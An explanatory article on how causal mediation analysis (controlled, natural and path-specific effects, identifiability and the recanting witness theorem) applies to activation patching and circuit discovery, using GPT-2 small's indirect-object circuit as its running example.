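# Path-specific causal effects and the claims of circuit discovery

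## Networks, circuits and patching

Circuit discovery is the attempt to find out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that explains a network's outputs by its internal computations. A typical finding is that two dozen components, connected in a specified way, make the model complete a certain kind of sentence correctly. Researchers identify these components mostly by experiment. In activation patching, they run the network on one prompt, replace an internal component's value with the value it took on another prompt, and record how the output changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) still describes this method as a central tool of the field.

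Replacing an intermediate value and watching the outcome is an old idea outside computing. Epidemiologists ask a question of the same form when they ask how much of a drug's effect runs through blood pressure and how much runs some other way. Causal mediation analysis gives such questions exact meanings, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of interpretability around it. Applying it to a network first requires treating the network as a system of causes.

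### The transformer and its residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits have a higher predicted probability of coming next.

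Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks). An attention head moves information between positions. At a given token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then outputs a weighted mix of information from those positions. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP processes each position separately.

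How these outputs combine matters a good deal for what follows. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running total, the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every component reads its input from the stream and adds its output back in. If x is the stream on entry to a layer with twelve heads, the layer computes

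u = x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x), and then v = u + m(u),

where the h's are the heads, m is the MLP and v goes on to the next layer. (A rescaling step before each read, layer normalisation, complicates this slightly.)

A head's output is added to the residual stream, so every later component can read it directly, as can the final step that computes the logits. The sum also still contains x, so information can always get past a component without going through it. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a direct path from the embedding to the logits that skips every layer and helps encode simple facts about word pairs, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The bypass of a component is the set of all routes from input to output that avoid it. For a single head, the bypass is most of the network. To block every route, an experimenter has to replace the whole residual stream at some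 depth, at every position that later layers still read.

### A forward pass as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable with causes in the model, a function that computes its value from theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected; the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter; the meat, if it is on the grill, cooks according to the flame. The equations can be drawn as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. If the knob is on high and an intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because changes travel only forward along the arrows.

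A network's forward pass, the computation that takes a prompt to its logits, is a model of this kind. The activations are the variables, the trained layers supply the functions, and the prompt sets the inputs. Mueller and colleagues write that the computation graph "is, by definition, the full causal graph" that explains how inputs become outputs. The experimenter can read and set every variable in it precisely, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. So the causal facts at the lowest level are already known, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that explanations at that level are not transparent to humans. Circuit researchers want a much smaller graph that still gets the behaviour right.

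Researchers who draw a causal graph of a network have to choose its nodes. A node can be a neuron, a head, a head at one token position, or a whole layer, and the choice affects what counts as a direct cause. If a head influences the logits through an MLP, its effect is indirect when the graph has a node for that MLP and direct when the graph has nodes only for heads.

Activation patching is an intervention like the one in the grill example, except that the constant comes from another run of the same network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some internal location and then adds z. To test this, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activation at that location, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If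 the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Agreement on every pair of inputs would show that the network uses the activation at that location as x + y. A location whose activation correlated with the sum but had no effect on later computation would fail the test.

### One patch, step by step

The running example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. This 2019 language model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. Even in 2022 it was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, and its circuit does not represent what interpretability can do now. It is a useful test case because the model is small and Wang and colleagues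 documented the circuit, including its failures, in unusual detail.

They scored the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). The model's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

This example uses two prompts that differ in one word. The clean prompt is the sentence above, on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The counterfactual prompt is a matched sentence that removes or changes that behaviour. Here it is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". A patch then works as follows.

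1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the outputs of the heads under test.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, and when the computation reaches those heads, overwrite their outputs with the stored ones. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered values.
3. Read off the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and compare it with an ordinary run on the clean prompt.

With that ordinary run there are three forward passes in all, which is also how *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, counts them. (One can equally patch from the clean run into the counterfactual one, and the two directions can give different answers.)

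Wang and colleagues performed this patch on four of the model's 144 heads, all in layers 7 and 8, and averaged the results over their dataset. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so it favored John nearly as strongly as it had favored Mary.

They also tried a different counterfactual, which swaps the first two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is still "Mary", but patching the same four heads from this sentence brought the logit difference down to −0.99, in favour of John. Their explanation is that the four heads carry information about where the repeated name first appeared as well as which name it was. The repeated name comes first in the swapped sentence, but Mary comes first in the clean one, so the patched signal steers later heads away from the right answer. Patching a component measures only the effect of what differs there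 between the two prompts.

The logit difference is similarly selective, since a component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to other scores partly for that reason. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a head that always takes one unit off the logit of a repeated name gets a score of 1 whatever the rest of the model does. With probabilities, two extra units of logit can add one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting point. However, the logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, which can happen when a patch simply damages the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the score or the method of corrupting the prompt could lead to different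 conclusions about which components matter.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed these steps to 26 of the 144 heads, which they divided into seven groups. Most groups act at a single token position, so the circuit covers only 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs.

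| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous Token | 2 | At the token after the first "John", copy in information about "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copied information to produce the same kind of signal by another route |
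| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last token, pick up the signal and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are knocked out |

The "S" stands for the subject of the second clause, and the S-Inhibition heads are the four from the patching experiment above. The evidence for the heads' roles is strong for the Name Movers but thinner elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, each of the three Name Movers put that name among its top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head. One Duplicate Token head and two Induction heads have such diffuse attention that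 the researchers call them "fuzzy". The eight Backup heads are those whose effect passed a 2 percent threshold after the knockout and that belonged to no other group. The researchers call this cut-off arbitrary, and at least one of the eight copies the subject instead of the indirect object. They could only speculate that the model contains heads that push against the right answer as a hedge against confident mistakes.

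Most of this work uses a third kind of counterfactual, a set of sentences called pABC. It keeps the fifteen sentence templates of the original task but fills them with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no name is the obvious answer, but the grammar stays the same and a name should still come next. Heads that detect the repetition or act on it therefore behave differently on pABC. Heads that register only that the text is English or that a name comes next should behave much as before, so the comparison doesn't reveal them. The circuit is an account of how the model picks which name to produce, given that it will produce one.

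### What a circuit claim asserts

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. They test this by knocking out every head at every position where the circuit does not use it, then checking whether the behaviour persists. A knockout replaces an activation with a value from a baseline, which may be a counterfactual prompt, a random prompt, an average, zero or noise. They rejected zero because it is arbitrary, later components may rely on the usual average, and the results were noisy. Instead, they used each head's average over pABC sentences of the same template, because the original sentences all repeat a name and an average over them would have preserved that information.

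The claim is that, on sentences from these templates, the 26 heads keep the average logit difference close to that of the whole model when pABC averages replace the other heads' outputs. The table of jobs is a further claim about what the heads compute, which the knockout experiment does not test.

Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the proposed circuit is replaced. Wang and colleagues measure it by the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's, so a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit.

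The gap for the 26 heads was 0.46, so they retained 87 percent of the original 3.56. The MLPs were an exception to "everything outside" and were all left running. Knocking out any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the behaviour. The 26 heads therefore produce the behaviour with the MLPs' help, and the circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

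A good faithfulness score also doesn't single out one circuit. A simpler version, with 13 heads and no Backup or Negative Name Movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. To distinguish between such circuits, Wang and colleagues added a completeness criterion: the circuit and the model should still behave similarly when one knocks out the same heads in both. When they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads, the smaller circuit proved incomplete, while the larger one appeared complete. But a search for the worst sets found some on which the larger circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

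## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects defined

Patching a component from the counterfactual run into the clean run can give an effect of a different size than patching it from the clean run into the counterfactual run. Epidemiologists studying intermediate variables found the same ambiguity decades ago and gave the two quantities different names.

A is the cause under study, here the prompt. Its two values of interest are a (the clean prompt, or in medicine the treatment) and a' (the counterfactual prompt, or no treatment). Y is the outcome, for instance a logit difference, and M is the mediator, a variable that lies between A and Y. Y(a) and M(a) are the values of Y and M when A equals a. Y(a, m) is the outcome when A equals a and an experimenter holds M at m. The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a').

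As an example, let the mediator be M = A and the outcome be Y = A + M + 2AM, where A is the input, with values a = 1 and a' = 0. Then Y(1) = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and Y(0) = 0, so the total effect is 4. We want to know how much of this effect goes through M.

### Controlled effects

One way to find out what A does without M's help is to hold M still. The controlled direct effect at level m is

CDE(m) = Y(a, m) − Y(a', m).

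In the small model this is (1 + m + 2m) − m, or 1 + 2m. The experimenter has to choose the level, and the effect is 1 if she holds M at 0 and 3 if she holds it at 1. Sometimes we want the effect at each level. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's direct effect with and without it.

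The indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding M fixed closes the route through M and leaves the edge from A to Y open. Isolating the indirect effect would require closing that edge while leaving the route through M open, but the edge has no variable on it to hold fixed, and holding A fixed closes both routes. Pearl had dismissed the indirect effect in his 2000 book as a concept without operational meaning.

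The total effect minus the controlled direct effect is not generally an indirect effect, because the difference can be positive even when nothing passes through M. If the equation for Y stays the same but M equals 1 whatever A is, the total effect is 4 − 1 = 3 and the controlled direct effect at m = 0 is 1. The difference is 2, although A has no influence on M. It comes from the product term, which makes the effect of A on Y larger when M is at its usual value of 1 than when the experimenter forces M to 0.

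The original objection is a little weaker for networks, because the "edge" from the prompt to the logits around a head consists of paths whose activations an experimenter can hold fixed. However, *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) states the difficulty in a form that still applies, which is that it is unclear at what values to hold the other variables.

### Natural effects and the aspirin patient

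Pearl's solution is to hold the mediator at the value it would take without treatment. He describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if she is treated, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. If a doctor gives her the same dose of aspirin with and without the drug, the drug affects her recovery, so it has a controlled direct effect at that dose. If her aspirin intake instead stays at zero, as it would without treatment, the drug does nothing for her, so what Pearl calls its natural direct effect is zero.

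Across a population, a controlled effect sets the mediator to the same predetermined level for everyone, while a natural effect keeps it at the level each person would have had under a'. Pearl gives the example of a manufacturer who hopes to remove a drug's headache side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Setting everybody's headaches to zero would be the wrong experiment, because people also get headaches for other reasons and would go on taking aspirin for those. The manufacturer wants to remove only the drug's influence on headaches. Similarly, replacing a head's output with zeros is a less targeted intervention than patching in its value from a matched prompt.

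Natural effects require a nested counterfactual, written Y(a, M(a')). This is the outcome when A equals a but M takes the value it would have had if A had been a'. One computes it in two steps:

1. Set A to a', let everything run, and write down M.
2. Set A to a, hold M at the value from the first step, and read off Y.

In the small model M(0) = 0, so Y(1, M(0)) = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Swapping the two values of A gives Y(0, M(1)) = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. If both arguments use the same value of A, Y(a, M(a)) equals Y(a).

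Nobody can carry out both steps on one patient under identical conditions, so estimating natural effects in medicine requires extra assumptions, which the next section covers. In a network, both steps are ordinary forward passes.

### Pure and total versions

Pearl was building on Robins and Greenland (1992), who sought in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* to separate an exposure's direct effects from those relayed through an intermediate variable. Their scheme contains two direct effects and two indirect ones. The change from a' to a can be treated as two switches, one controlling what reaches Y directly and the other what reaches M. Getting from Y(a') to Y(a) means flipping both, and there are two effects of each kind because either switch can be flipped first.

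In the small model, flipping the direct switch first raises the outcome from 0 to Y(1, M(0)) = 1, and then flipping the mediator's switch raises it to 4. Flipping the mediator's switch first raises the outcome from 0 to Y(0, M(1)) = 1, and then flipping the direct switch raises it to 4. Each route therefore contributes 1 if its switch is flipped first and 3 if it is flipped second. Robins and Greenland call an effect pure when the other route is still at its reference setting, and total when the other route has already changed.

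Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, illustrate the pure direct effect with smoking as the cause, high blood pressure as the mediator and a heart attack as the outcome. The effect compares a person's outcome as a non-smoker with their outcome if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have as a non-smoker.

The table gives all the definitions, with values for the small model, the same model without its product term, and the aspirin patient. For the patient, in the last column, M = A and Y = AM, where Y = 1 means recovery. This coding assumes that aspirin alone does not cure her.

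| Quantity | Definition | Y = A + M + 2AM | Y = A + M | Y = AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total direct effect | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction term (INT) | total indirect − pure indirect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

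Without the product term, each route is worth 1 whichever goes first, and the pure and total versions agree. With it, the two pure effects add up to 2, which is too little, and the two total effects add up to 6, which is too much. The missing or double-counted 2 is the interaction term. Written out in full,

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a'),

and adding this to the two pure effects cancels everything except Y(a) − Y(a'). Hence

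total effect = pure direct + pure indirect + INT,

or 4 = 1 + 1 + 2. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this three-way split in 2013. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, read its third term as the extent to which the direct and indirect pathways interact in their effect on the outcome. The older two-way splits both follow from it. Adding INT to the indirect part gives 4 = 1 + 3, and adding it to the direct part gives 4 = 3 + 1. Nothing in the arithmetic favours one over the other, because the 2 arises only when both routes are active.

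The aspirin patient is the extreme case, in which both pure effects are zero and the total effect is entirely interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of the same kind from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. A researcher who looked only at the pure effects would conclude that neither the drug's direct action nor the protein matters.

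INT can also be negative. If either A or M is enough by itself to produce an outcome of 1, each pure effect is 1, but the total direct and total indirect effects are both 0, because the outcome still occurs through one route when the other is removed. INT is then −1. A researcher who computed only the total indirect effect would miss a mediator that can produce the whole outcome on its own.

If Y = αA + βM + γAM, the interaction term is γ(a − a')(M(a) − M(a')). It is zero when γ = 0 or when the change in A does not change M. Nonlinearity in M alone does not create an interaction. If Y = A + M², for example, the pure and total versions of each effect are still equal, because the contributions of A and M add.

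Whether the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect depends on the units of the outcome. If Y = 2^A × 3^M and M = A, the four possible outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the interaction term INT is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, the same system has no interaction. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that one can decompose ratios as well as differences, with the direct and indirect parts multiplying to give the total. A claim that a component interacts with the rest of a model should therefore specify whether the output is in logits or probabilities.

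VanderWeele later split the pure direct effect as well. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* divides it into the controlled direct effect at a chosen level of M and a "reference interaction", which arises because M's value under a' may differ from that level. This explains the extra 2 in the earlier case, where M was always 1. The pure direct effect there is 3, the sum of a controlled direct effect of 1 and a reference interaction of 2. Both versions of the indirect effect are zero, as they should be.

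### What "natural" refers to

Pearl adopted the definition of the pure direct effect and, as Robins and Richardson note, renamed it the "natural" direct effect. His natural indirect effect, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), is the change in an untreated patient's outcome if she were given as much aspirin as she would have taken under treatment. This is the same as the pure indirect effect, and it equals 1 in the small model.

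Many later authors use "natural indirect effect" to mean the total indirect effect instead. Steen and Vansteelandt say that they adopt Pearl's terminology, yet they define the natural indirect effect as Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)), which is the total indirect effect, or 3. The statistical software SAS likewise computes its "NIE" as the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction, which equals the total indirect effect. The change has a good reason, since the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect sum to the total effect, while Pearl's pair does not. A few authors avoid the problem by combining the two vocabularies. For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects.

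Confusing the pure and total indirect effects is often harmless. They differ by exactly the mediated interaction, INT, which can be small. In one worked example in the SAS documentation, INT is 0.06 and the pure indirect effect is 2.63. But a network's components need not combine additively, so INT may be larger there. From here on, "pure indirect effect" means Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') and "total indirect effect" means Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), whatever name a particular paper gives them.

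The total version of a direct or indirect effect is the pure version for the opposite change, with its sign reversed. Pearl proves that the total effect of moving from a' to a equals the natural indirect effect of that move minus the natural direct effect of the reverse move, from a back to a'. In the small model the reverse direct effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1) = 1 − 4 = −3, and 1 − (−3) = 4. This is the split into a pure indirect and a total direct effect in other notation, though Pearl remarks on how strange it looks. An interpretability researcher who swaps the labels "clean" and "counterfactual" therefore also swaps pure for total, even if every forward pass stays the same.

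### Effects along chosen paths

Direct and indirect effects divide the paths from A to Y into two groups, those that avoid M and those that pass through it. Circuit claims are usually more specific than this. The indirect effect through the S-Inhibition heads, for example, combines their influence on the Name Movers with their influence along every other path that leaves those heads.

Pearl shows what a finer definition requires with a graph in which X affects Z, Z affects W, and W affects Y, while X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. One can isolate the effect along the longest route, X → Z → W → Y, by choosing which values each equation receives. The equation for W gets the new value of Z but the old value of X, and the equation for Y gets the new value of W but the old value of Z. Holding Z or W constant would not work, because both must change to carry the effect.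 Pearl concludes that selecting the signals that drive a mechanism may be more fundamental to causation than overriding its output.

Avin and colleagues state the general definition, which they take over from Pearl. In the notation used here it has four steps.

1. Choose a set of edges, g, along which the change in the input may travel.
2. Compute every variable's value under a'. These are the reference values.
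3. In each variable's equation, leave free the inputs that arrive along edges in g, and replace every other input with its reference value.
4. In this modified model, change A from a' to a. The resulting change in Y is the path-specific effect for g.

The starting point of step 4 is the same as in the original model. When A equals a', the free inputs also take their reference values, so freezing the other inputs doesn't change the outcome, which is Y(a').

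The small model has three edges: A → M, M → Y and A → Y. If g contains only A → Y, the equation for Y uses the live value of A and the frozen value M(0) = 0. It reduces to Y = A, so the pure direct effect is 1. If g contains the other two edges, the equation for Y uses A frozen at 0 and the live value of M. It reduces to Y = M, so the pure indirect effect is also 1. Natural direct and indirect effects are thus special cases of path-specific effects. This construction gives their pure versions because everything outside g stays at a'. The total version of either effect is the total effect minus the pure effect of the remaining routes, here 4 − 1 = 3. Steen and Vansteelandt define total effects for arbitrary bundles of paths in the same way.

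It also follows that path-specific effects need not sum to the total effect. The two paths have effects of 1 each, but the full graph has an effect of 4, and neither path alone accounts for the remaining 2.

With more than one mediator, a component may have to take a value that it has under neither input. Steen and Vansteelandt's example is a job-search workshop (A) that may reduce depressive symptoms (Y) by raising participants' confidence (L) or by getting them re-employed (M), where confidence also improves the chance of re-employment. To isolate the path A → M → Y, which leaves confidence out, one needs the outcome

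Y(a', L(a'), M(a, L(a'))).

The inner term, M(a, L(a')), is a person's employment status if she attended the workshop but came away no more confident than before. It may differ from both M(a) and M(a'), so we cannot copy it from either ordinary run. Even in a network, where we can inspect every value, we must compute it separately.

### The AZT graph

Avin and colleagues illustrate their definition with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their model AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Pneumonia leads to treatment with antibiotics, and headaches lead patients to take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly, which gives eight edges:

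- AZT → pneumonia, AZT → headaches, AZT → survival
- pneumonia → antibiotics, pneumonia → survival
- headaches → painkillers
- antibiotics → survival, painkillers → survival

Leaving only the AZT → survival edge open gives the direct effect, which is the effect AZT would have on survival if it had no side effects. Freezing only that edge gives the indirect effect, which is the effect AZT has on survival solely through its side effects and their treatments.

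Other questions fit neither description. Someone who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. Answering this means freezing the single edge antibiotics → survival and leaving the other seven open. Avin and colleagues propose comparing the result with the total effect of AZT. Let S be survival and B be antibiotics. The path-specific effect is S(a, B(a')) − S(a'), and the total effect is S(a) − S(a'). Subtracting the first from the second gives S(a) − S(a, B(a')), the total indirect effect through antibiotics. In a network, overwriting one component's output during a clean run amounts to freezing all the edges that leave it.

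Freezing different sets of edges can define the same effect. Avin and colleagues prove that when all the edges leaving a variable are frozen, freezing all the edges entering it instead gives the same effect. In this graph, headaches and painkillers each have one cause and one effect, so freezing painkillers → survival is equivalent to freezing headaches → painkillers, which is equivalent to freezing AZT → headaches. All three describe a patient who takes AZT but uses painkillers as she would if she weren't taking it.

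The same move works only once for antibiotics, shifting the block from antibiotics → survival back to pneumonia → antibiotics. It can't go further back because pneumonia also affects survival directly, and that edge has to stay open. Pneumonia must then influence survival as it would with AZT and influence antibiotic use as it would without AZT. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness and prove that its presence makes the effect impossible to determine from experiments on patients, no matter how many of the model's variables the experimenters can set.

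## When such effects can be identified, and what changes inside a network

An effect can be defined exactly and still be impossible to measure. An effect is identified if the data and stated assumptions together determine its value uniquely. Observing the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')) directly would require testing the same patients with and without treatment, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. Group averages are easier to obtain, so researchers try to derive the average nested outcome from them.

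### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

Two randomised trials supply most of the pieces. A trial that randomises the treatment shows how M varies among people under a'. A trial that randomises both the treatment and the mediator shows how Y varies at each combination of a and m. Neither trial shows how the two go together, for example whether the patients who would take aspirin when untreated are also the ones for whom the drug works best with aspirin. The usual solution is to assume that there is no such connection:

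Y(a, m) is independent of M(a'), for every value m.

This assumption is called cross-world independence, because Y(a, m) belongs to a world where the patient gets the treatment and M(a') to a world where she doesn't. With it, the probability of a nested outcome follows in three steps, which Steen and Vansteelandt set out as follows:

P(Y(a, M(a')) = y)
= Σₘ P(Y(a, m) = y and M(a') = m)
= Σₘ P(Y(a, m) = y) × P(M(a') = m)
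= Σₘ P(Y = y | A = a, M = m) × P(M = m | A = a').

The first line sorts people by the mediator value they would have under a'. The second uses cross-world independence to split the joint probability into a product. The third replaces each factor with an observable quantity, which is valid if the study randomises A and nothing except A influences both M and Y. If M and Y have other common causes, the same derivation works within each group of people who have the same values of those causes, provided the researchers have measured them and A does not affect them.

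The last line is Pearl's mediation formula. In terms of averages, it makes the pure indirect effect equal to

Σₘ E[Y | A = a', M = m] × (P(M = m | A = a) − P(M = m | A = a')).

The treatment stays at a', and only the distribution of the mediator changes. The matching expression for the pure direct effect averages the controlled direct effects, weighting each by how common its mediator value is under a'.

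The formula can be far off if the independence assumption fails. Suppose that half of all untreated patients take aspirin, and that treated patients recover half the time whether the experimenter gives them aspirin or withholds it. The formula then puts the recovery rate for treated patients who keep their untreated aspirin habits at one half. But perhaps the habitual aspirin takers are exactly the people who need aspirin for the drug to work, and the drug works for everyone else only without it. Then every treated patient who keeps those habits recovers. If instead the drug works for the habitual takers only without aspirin and for everyone else only with it, none of them recover. The two trials could give the same results whether half, all or none of these patients would recover.

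Without the assumption, one can still calculate limits. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) gives the tightest limits the data allow when M and Y are both yes-or-no variables. In the example, these are 0 and 1, so the data don't narrow down the nested outcome at all. The limits are more useful if, say, only a tenth of untreated patients take aspirin, and treated patients recover 80 percent of the time without it and 60 percent with it. They are then 0.7 and 0.9, and the formula gives 0.78.

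### Confounders that the treatment affects

Adjusting for common causes of M and Y fails when the treatment changes one of those causes. In the job-search example, the workshop (A) may change confidence (L), a common cause of re-employment (M) and depressive symptoms (Y). Ignoring L leaves the relation between M and Y confounded, but holding L fixed blocks A → L → M → Y, which is part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

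The algebra shows what is missing. Let each variable depend on its causes and on a random term of its own. Then M(a') depends on L(a'), while Y(a, m) depends on L(a). Both values of L come from the same person, with the same random term, so they are generally correlated, and the correlation carries over to M(a') and Y(a, m). Steen and Vansteelandt show that the probability of the nested outcome becomes

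Σ P(Y = y | a, l, m) × P(M = m | a', l') × P(L(a) = l and L(a') = l'),

where the sum runs over l, l' and m. Experiments can supply the first two factors. The third asks how confident the same person would be both with the workshop and without it, and measuring L more carefully doesn't help.

Such variables are common in practice. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* examines how much of the benefit of bystander CPR comes from restoring circulation before the patient reaches hospital. Heart rhythm is an obvious variable to adjust for, but ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun, and the compressions may have changed it. The researchers therefore treat their rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound.

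### The recanting witness theorem

Pearl had found one path-specific effect that even a complete set of measured variables could not identify, and he left the general question to his readers as an open problem. Avin and colleagues solved it with a condition on the graph, which generalises the position of pneumonia in the AZT example. A variable R, other than the input, is a recanting witness if

- an open path leads from the input to R,
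- an open path leads from R to the outcome, and
- a blocked path also leads from R to the outcome.

A path is "open" if the change in the input is allowed to travel along it. A recanting witness prevents experiments from identifying the effect. Without one, experiments can identify the effect if no hidden factor influences two or more of the variables.

The second half of the theorem holds because, without a witness, we can move every block upstream until all the blocked edges leave the input. Each later variable then needs only one value, and the calculation splits into separate experiments. In the AZT graph, for example, researchers can find the survival rate patients would have on AZT if they used painkillers as they would without it. They average the survival rates on AZT at each level of headache, weighting each by how common that level is without AZT.

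In the workshop example, confidence is a witness for the whole effect through re-employment but not for the single path A → M → Y. That path keeps confidence at L(a') throughout, so confidence never has to take two values, and the effect is identifiable if the researchers have measured confidence. How to identify it when they haven't is still being researched. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, recover this effect using two measured stand-ins for the missing variable and further assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to it.

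For the first half of the theorem, Avin and colleagues construct two models that no experiment can distinguish. Both have the edges A → R, R → V, V → Y and R → Y, with a = 1 and a' = 0. A hidden factor U, equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, determines how R responds to A. V copies R. Y is 1 if R is 1, V is 1, or a fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise.

| U | R under a', first model | R under a', second model | R under a, both models |
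|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both models R equals 1 with probability 2/3 under a' and 1/3 under a. All the other equations are the same. An experimenter who sets A, R, V or Y, alone or in any combination, will therefore see identical results from both models, however many subjects she tests.

For the effect along A → R → V → Y, with the edge R → Y blocked, V receives the value R takes under a, while Y also directly receives the value R takes under a'. So Y equals 1 if either value of R is 1 or if the coin lands heads. In the first model, one of the two values is always 1, so Y = 1 with probability 1. In the second, both values are 0 when U = 3, and Y then equals 1 only if the coin lands heads, so the probability is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

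To get the effect, we subtract the probability that Y = 1 under a', which is 5/6 in both models. The path's effect is therefore 1/6 in the first model and 0 in the second. In the second model, the path makes no difference to any individual, whatever their U and however the coin lands.

The theorem assumes no particular form for the model, so its conclusion need not hold for specific forms, such as the linear models Avin and colleagues mention. In a linear model, the average outcome depends only on the average of R under each input, so it doesn't matter how the two values of R pair up within a person.

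### An untestable assumption and a way around it

Even without a recanting witness, the mediation formula relies on cross-world independence, an assumption that nobody can ordinarily check. *A First Course in Causal Inference (2023)* describes it as stronger than the other conditions because no physical experiment can ensure it, and *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators (2026)* still lists it as untestable. The exception would be a trial in which each person goes through one condition, returns completely to her earlier state, and then goes through the other. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020), following Robins and Greenland, calls this a "crossover trial without carryover effects".

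Pearl defends the assumption by arguing that it follows from a causal model in which each variable has its own independent random term, so M(a') depends only on M's term and Y(a, m) only on Y's. That independence is a substantive assumption, and the usual checks for confounding don't establish it. Andrews and Didelez imagine a gene that slows people's walking by damaging their knees. Knee replacement removes that effect, but the gene also makes surgical scars more likely, and scars lower quality of life. The gene affects walking speed but not quality of life at a given speed among people who don't have the operation, and the reverse is true among those who do. It is therefore not a common cause of walking speed and quality of life in either group. But carriers would walk slowly without surgery and have a lower quality of life at a given speed with it, so M(a'), walking speed without surgery,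 is correlated with Y(a, m), quality of life with surgery at a given speed.

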